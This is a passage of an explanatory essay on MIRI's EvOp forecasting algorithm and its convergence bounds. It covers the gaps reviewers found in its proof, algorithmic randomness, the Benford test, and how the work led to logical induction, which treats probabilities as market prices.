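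Theorem 2 bounds how long EvOp takes to match $f_z$, which Theorem 1 does not. It applies to a finite collection of forecasters that never abstain, where every rival keeps disagreeing with $f_z$. The answer to prediction $t$ has arrived by step $g(t)$, and each rival has disagreed with $f_z$ again after step $t$ by step $h(t)$. With probability at least $1 - p$, EvOp matches $f_z$ exactly from some step $N$ on, where $N$ is found by applying $h \circ g$ repeatedly, starting from 1. The paper gives the number of repetitions as proportional to $\log p$, but $\log p$ is negative, so it should be $\log(1/p)$.

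Each application of $h \circ g$ guarantees one more completed test, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of tests. In the coin example, each application multiplies the step number by about ten. With the settings from the run above and $p = 5\%$, the proof's constants give a guarantee only after about 6,000 coins, or $10^{6000}$ predictions. The balanced run took 36 coins, so the bound is very loose even where it applies.

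"To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement," Garrabrant and colleagues write. When the outcomes come from running all programs on a universal Turing machine, some programs never produce an output, so $g$ is infinite and Theorem 2 gives no bound at all. Leaving those programs out would not help much, because no computable function limits how long the others run. (If one did, it would solve the halting problem.)

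### Gaps in the proof and their repair

Open Philanthropy's reviewers read the second arXiv version, which had several gaps in this argument. The first external reviewer wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established", but suspected that considerable effort could fix the proof. Soares had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect.

The most important gap was in how the draft described what a forecaster knows when it makes a test prediction. The inequality requires the luck term $r$ to average zero given that knowledge, but the draft's description used the total length of the test sequence, which can depend on the future. For example, suppose two forecasters stop disagreeing as soon as a coin lands tails. Anyone who knows that there will be another test after this one then knows that the current coin will land heads, so 0.5 is no longer the best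 prediction.

The proof can be repaired because it never needs the total length. Whether a prediction becomes the fifth test, for example, depends only on earlier observations, because anyone can check by running `testseq` on the record so far. Learning that a prediction is a test therefore reveals nothing new about its answer. The reviewer pointed to a classical result of this kind, Doob's optional skipping. A fair game stays fair if a player decides which rounds to bet on by looking only at earlier rounds.

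The second gap was that the draft took an inequality for a fixed number of tests and applied it to the number completed by step $n$, which is random. If heads arrive sooner than tails, that number depends on the results. The reviewer suggested proving the bound for each fixed number of tests and then covering all the possible numbers. The fourth version does this by adding up the probabilities, although some of its formulas still contain the random number.

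The draft also assumed without proof that its sequence of observation records was a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. This is easy to justify because each state is the complete record so far, which includes all earlier states. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that Jessica Taylor had posted clarifications confirming both the Markov property and the point about earlier observations. The repairs are short and leave the algorithm unchanged.

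### Does assuming a perfect forecaster make the result easy?

The reviewers' more basic complaint was that Theorem 1 applies only if the collection already contains a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions. A better proof would not remove this requirement. If the true probability is 10% and the best forecaster in the collection always predicts 10.1%, the theorem provides no guarantee.

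Open Philanthropy's internal reviewer compared the problem to covariate shift, in which a learner trains on one mix of cases and then faces another. Delays have a similar effect because the answers that have arrived may not resemble those still to come. The reviewer wrote that covariate shift is well known to do no harm if the model is well specified, meaning that the truth is among the candidates. In that case, learning from any subset of the data leads to the right answer. The paper therefore assumes that a predictor that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones. The reviewer thought this assumption was most of what the paper needed to explain.

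The first external reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in another month or two. The second thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two". That estimate rests partly on a misreading, because the reviewer thought the main result was that the algorithm finishes in finite time, but the paper proves that its predictions converge. The central idea is still easy to find. After reading only the abstract, the internal reviewer sketched a strategy of waiting for each answer before learning from the next, and added that it would be "pretty lame" if that were the actual algorithm. The reviewer later realized that this strategy would get stuck on an answer that never came.

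Soares replied that the result is less trivial than it looks, because EvOp succeeds even in the coin environment, where standard methods struggle. This is a fair answer to the point about covariate shift, since exponential weighting fails in that environment even with a perfect forecaster on the list. The learner must also avoid treating 100,000 copies of one coin as 100,000 separate pieces of evidence. A Bayesian with a full model of the environment would do this automatically, because the model would include that the copies always match. EvOp's forecasters supply only one prediction at a time and no information about how the outcomes are related, so EvOp needs the waiting rule instead.

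Soares mostly agreed with the reviewers about the size of the contribution. He wrote that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with", that it added little to existing knowledge, and that the paper was not particularly compelling on its own. The internal reviewer thought the work could still become relevant to AI safety if someone significantly relaxed the requirement of a Bayes-optimal forecaster.

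## From EvOp to logical induction

EvOp's guarantee applies to environments that produce outcomes at random, but the digits of pi are fixed. Applying the guarantee to them requires a sense in which a fixed sequence can count as random. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor looked for one in an existing theory, found that the theory did not help with computations, and left finding a suitable definition as an open problem.

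### Randomness in a fixed sequence

The theory is algorithmic randomness, which studies what it means for a particular string of bits to be random. Its oldest definition comes from the mathematician Per Martin-Löf. A string is Martin-Löf random if it has every property that a program can check and that a series of coin tosses has with probability 1, such as the share of heads approaching one half.

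EvOp's guarantee rests on two lemmas that also hold with probability 1: a Bayes-optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded, and the score of a forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it grows without limit. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor conclude that both lemmas, and therefore EvOp's guarantee, hold on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

Their example is Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a program made of random bits will halt. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random. If EvOp could consult every Turing machine as a forecaster, it would converge to the best computable prediction, which is a 50% chance that each digit is 1. This is correct but useless, since the aim was to find patterns in large computations using fast forecasters.

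The digits of pi aren't random under this definition. A program can test whether a string differs from pi somewhere, and a series of coin tosses will pass that test with probability 1, but pi itself fails it. Every computable sequence fails the same kind of test, so the definition excludes the sequences the paper is about.

A useful definition would consider only the patterns that a forecaster with limited resources could find. A polynomial-time forecaster, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, can't compare a string with digits of pi that it has no time to compute. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor suggested calling a sequence random relative to a class of forecasters if it has every probability-1 property that one of those forecasters can check. They expected EvOp to work on such sequences, because a rival that beat the best forecaster would have found a pattern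 that random sequences lack. They did not formalize this argument, and it is incomplete because it deals with one rival at a time, while the first lemma requires a single bound that holds against infinitely many.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues had already used a narrower definition of this kind in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015). They asked how likely it is that a number such as 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and the share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is $\log_{10} 2$, or about 30.1%, as Benford's law predicts. An algorithm passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for these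 claims converge to $\log_{10} 2$.

An algorithm could pass by having 30.1% written into it. The generalized test therefore requires the right frequency on every *irreducible pattern*, a set of sentences in which no fast program can pick out a subset with a noticeably different frequency of truth. Suppose a program $k$ bits long selects sentences from the set, and a share $r$ of the first $m$ it selects are provable. For an irreducible pattern with probability $p$,

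$$|r - p| < \frac{c\,k\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every program. If a coin with bias $p$ decided which sentences were true, the set would almost surely meet this condition.

The algorithm in the report finds the frequency by comparing reference classes. To predict the $N$th sentence, it tries the probabilities $0, 1/N, 2/N$ and so on up to 1. It considers pairs of short programs that each pick out a class of sentences including the $N$th. The first program defines a reference class, and the second picks out part of that class. A candidate probability gets a penalty if it is far from the frequency of truth in that part, or if the first program is long. For each second program, the algorithm uses the reference class with the lowest penalty. It then outputs the candidate whose worst penalty, over all the second programs, is smallest. EvOp similarly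 chooses forecasters by their worst score against any rival.

This algorithm's guarantee would not cover the repeated coins, which EvOp can handle. After each coin, the share of heads so far is either at least 90% or at most 10%, so the share never converges and the sequence is not an irreducible pattern.

The other limitation is logical. As one adds more pairs of negations in front of a sentence, the algorithm's probabilities converge to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the probabilities converge if the sentence is neither. They ended the report by asking whether any machine could pass the generalized test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

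### Two requirements that were hard to combine

Garrabrant developed the next results in posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI credits "Concrete Failure of the Solomonoff Approach" and "The Entangled Benford Test" with laying the groundwork for the EvOp paper. "Uniform Coherence 2" defined the property that the companion paper calls inductive coherence, and "The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent" identified a predictor that has it. By April 2016, MIRI had separate papers on two requirements.

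Inductive coherence concerns provable relations between claims, while EvOp is designed to match frequencies. For example, given a long series of machines and the claims "this machine outputs an odd number" and "this machine outputs an even number" about each one, an inductively coherent predictor eventually gives each pair probabilities that sum to at most 1, even if it cannot yet prove that the claims exclude each other.

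A predictor can meet either requirement without the other. If it gives a digit of pi a 91% chance of being a 7 and a 1% chance of being each of the other nine digits, its probabilities are logically consistent but badly wrong about frequencies. EvOp might copy one forecaster for the odd claim and another for the even claim, and nothing forces the two probabilities to sum to 1. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor say they have no reason to expect EvOp to respect such relations.

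Soares reported that, to MIRI's surprise, the simple algorithms for the two requirements seemed incompatible. He did not say exactly where they conflict, or claim that every pair of algorithms for these requirements must conflict. In *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing *Logical Induction*, he wrote that the new method came from Garrabrant's attempts to meet both requirements at once.

### Beliefs as market prices

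Logical induction treats a probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow deductive process publishes some theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the listed prices. A trader is a strategy for placing orders, and logical induction considers only traders whose orders for day $n$ can be computed in time polynomial in $n$.

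A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth could rise without limit but could never fall below some fixed amount. Each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far gives a possible value for its net worth. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. Once it appears, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

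This condition covers both April requirements. Suppose the market keeps pricing "odd" and "even" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most a dollar, so it makes at least 20 cents on every machine without running any. If the market instead keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader can sell those shares and make an average of 40 cents on each. A logical inductor cannot keep mispricing shares in either way.

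The trader who sells both "odd" and "even" has no opinion about what the machine will output. *Logical Induction* identifies this as an important difference from standard methods of combining experts, which require every expert to predict the outcome. A trader can improve the prices by correcting one inconsistency and ignoring everything else. The passage doesn't mention EvOp, but EvOp is one of these standard methods, since it copies the whole prediction of one forecaster.

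They also give an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day, it combines the orders of a growing number of traders and searches for prices at which the combined orders could make at most a tiny profit. These prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when the price reaches 50 cents.

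The paper lists 17 properties that researchers have wanted from reasoning of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. In the list, they cite both April papers as earlier attempts, *Inductive Coherence* under approximate coherence and the EvOp paper, with the Benford test, under the learning of statistical patterns. They call this last requirement difficult to state formally.

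### What became of the repeated coins

*Logical Induction* contains a deterministic version of the coin environment, a sequence of sentences that it calls "clusters". The sequence replaces each coin with a claim that some distant digit of pi is even, and repeats that claim as many times as the forecasters had to predict the coin. The digits are too far out for anyone to compute in time, so a good reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%.

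That reasoner's record will look terrible, because the latest cluster always outweighs all the earlier ones. This pattern made average regret useless for judging forecasters in the April paper, and here it means a reasoner can't be judged by whether half of its 50% predictions came true. Three of the five authors also wrote the April paper, but they don't cite it at this point.

For the sequence as a whole, Garrabrant and colleagues can show only that the gap between the average probability and the frequency of truth keeps returning to about zero. Their Theorem 4.3.8 gives a stronger result for sentences that are far enough apart. If a program can work out the answer to each selected sentence before the inductor has to price the next, then

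$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i) - T_i\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} \to 0.$$

Here $P_i(\phi_i)$ is the price of the $i$th sentence on day $i$, $T_i$ is 1 if that sentence is provable and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ indicate which sentences are selected.

The spacing condition closely resembles the April paper's independent subsequences, in which a forecaster learns each outcome before making its next prediction. "Logical Induction" doesn't mention the resemblance, and the two papers use the idea differently. EvOp uses it to choose between forecasters, while Theorem 4.3.8 uses it to describe the inductor's own errors. Unlike EvOp's guarantee, the theorem doesn't require any forecaster to be Bayes-optimal. But it guarantees only that errors average out on each suitable selection, not that the inductor does as well as the best forecaster available.

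Garrabrant and colleagues credit the April paper when they discuss pseudorandom sequences. They call a sequence of sentences *pseudorandom with frequency $p$* if the fraction of true sentences converges to $p$ in every infinite subsequence that a fast program can select, even using the market's prices. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence on day $n$ then converges to $p$. This defines randomness for fixed sequences and limited reasoners, which the April paper had not done. That distant digits of pi satisfy this definition is still an assumption, though a very plausible one.

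The clusters don't satisfy this definition, because their frequency of truth never converges. *Logical Induction* therefore relaxes it to check only selections whose total weight between day $n$ and day $f(n)$ stays below a fixed limit, for some chosen function $f$. If $f(n) = 10n$, for instance, a selection can give each cluster only a limited total weight, however many copies the cluster contains. The frequency of truth then converges to 50%, and so do the inductor's prices. *Logical Induction* refers readers to the April paper for the reasons for this change.

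The relaxed theorem also avoids the April paper's problem with decaying weights, which someone would have to fit to each environment. It requires only that *some* suitable $f$ exist. The inductor doesn't need $f$ as an input, so the same inductor can handle coins that repeat at different rates.

The limit on losses rules out the gamblers. Suppose a trader buys a share in every sentence at 50 cents. By the end of the sixth cluster, it has spent $50,000 on 100,000 copies of one claim, and its earlier winnings are at most about $5,600. It could therefore be down by more than $44,000, and this possible loss grows about tenfold with each cluster. Because its possible losses have no limit, the trader doesn't count as exploiting the market, however lucky it is.

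A trader that exploits the market has to limit how much it has at stake while it waits for answers. One trader in the proofs does this by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. EvOp's waiting rule works much the same way, allowing each comparison only one unanswered test at a time. *Logical Induction* doesn't mention this parallel either.

Logical inductors also do better on the halting problem, where EvOp's comparisons may never be resolved. If a fast method generates programs that all halt, an inductor learns to expect them to halt about as quickly as the method can produce them. If the programs all provably run forever, it learns to expect that just as quickly. MIRI explains that if programs run forever but this can't be proved, the inductor learns not to expect them to halt soon.

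### Still no useful convergence rates

Logical induction is no more practical than EvOp. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and they prove that no computable function gives the time a logical inductor takes to recognize theorems.

Their proof supposes that such a function exists. For any provable sentence and any level below 100%, it would give a deadline after which the inductor's probability stays above that level. A program could then decide whether a given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a level and a day past its deadline on which the probability is still below that level. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, only the second does, because the inductor's probability converges to something below 100%. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory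 strong enough to describe computations, so no such function exists.

EvOp had a similar problem, since its convergence bound disappears when some programs never halt. *Logical Induction* suggests comparing its algorithm with Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run, rather than with practical software. Solomonoff induction combines many predictors and rewards the accurate ones, and practical methods built on the same principle often work well. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will lead to practical methods too. One could take a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then use standard optimization to find approximately stable prices. In 2016, nobody had tested whether this would learn logical patterns well.

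### How MIRI and its reviewers saw the work

MIRI valued the two April papers mainly as a pair. Soares counted them as a single result when he suggested work for Open Philanthropy to review, and wrote that the interesting part was the relationship between them. Before the reviews came in, he gave a 70% chance that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, would see the two together as real progress on logical uncertainty. He thought someone like the computer scientist Scott Aaronson might find the pair "exciting but very preliminary".

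Logical induction supports his view that the two papers mattered more together than either did alone. But the reviewers had been asked about the April papers, and their low opinion of EvOp as a separate contribution could be right even if EvOp led to later work. Soares called the later formalism much more interesting and general.

An internal reviewer of the companion paper objected to studying what a system does in the limit, arguing that safety depends on whether a particular system behaves reasonably now. Inductive coherence allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing time. The reviewer preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are. The objection applies equally to the logical induction criterion. One can change a logical inductor's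 prices on any finite number of days and it will still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about its beliefs on any given day.

Soares agreed that research like double Q-learning was a good place to focus effort, but he thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it and MIRI could add more elsewhere. He saw MIRI's work as using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.
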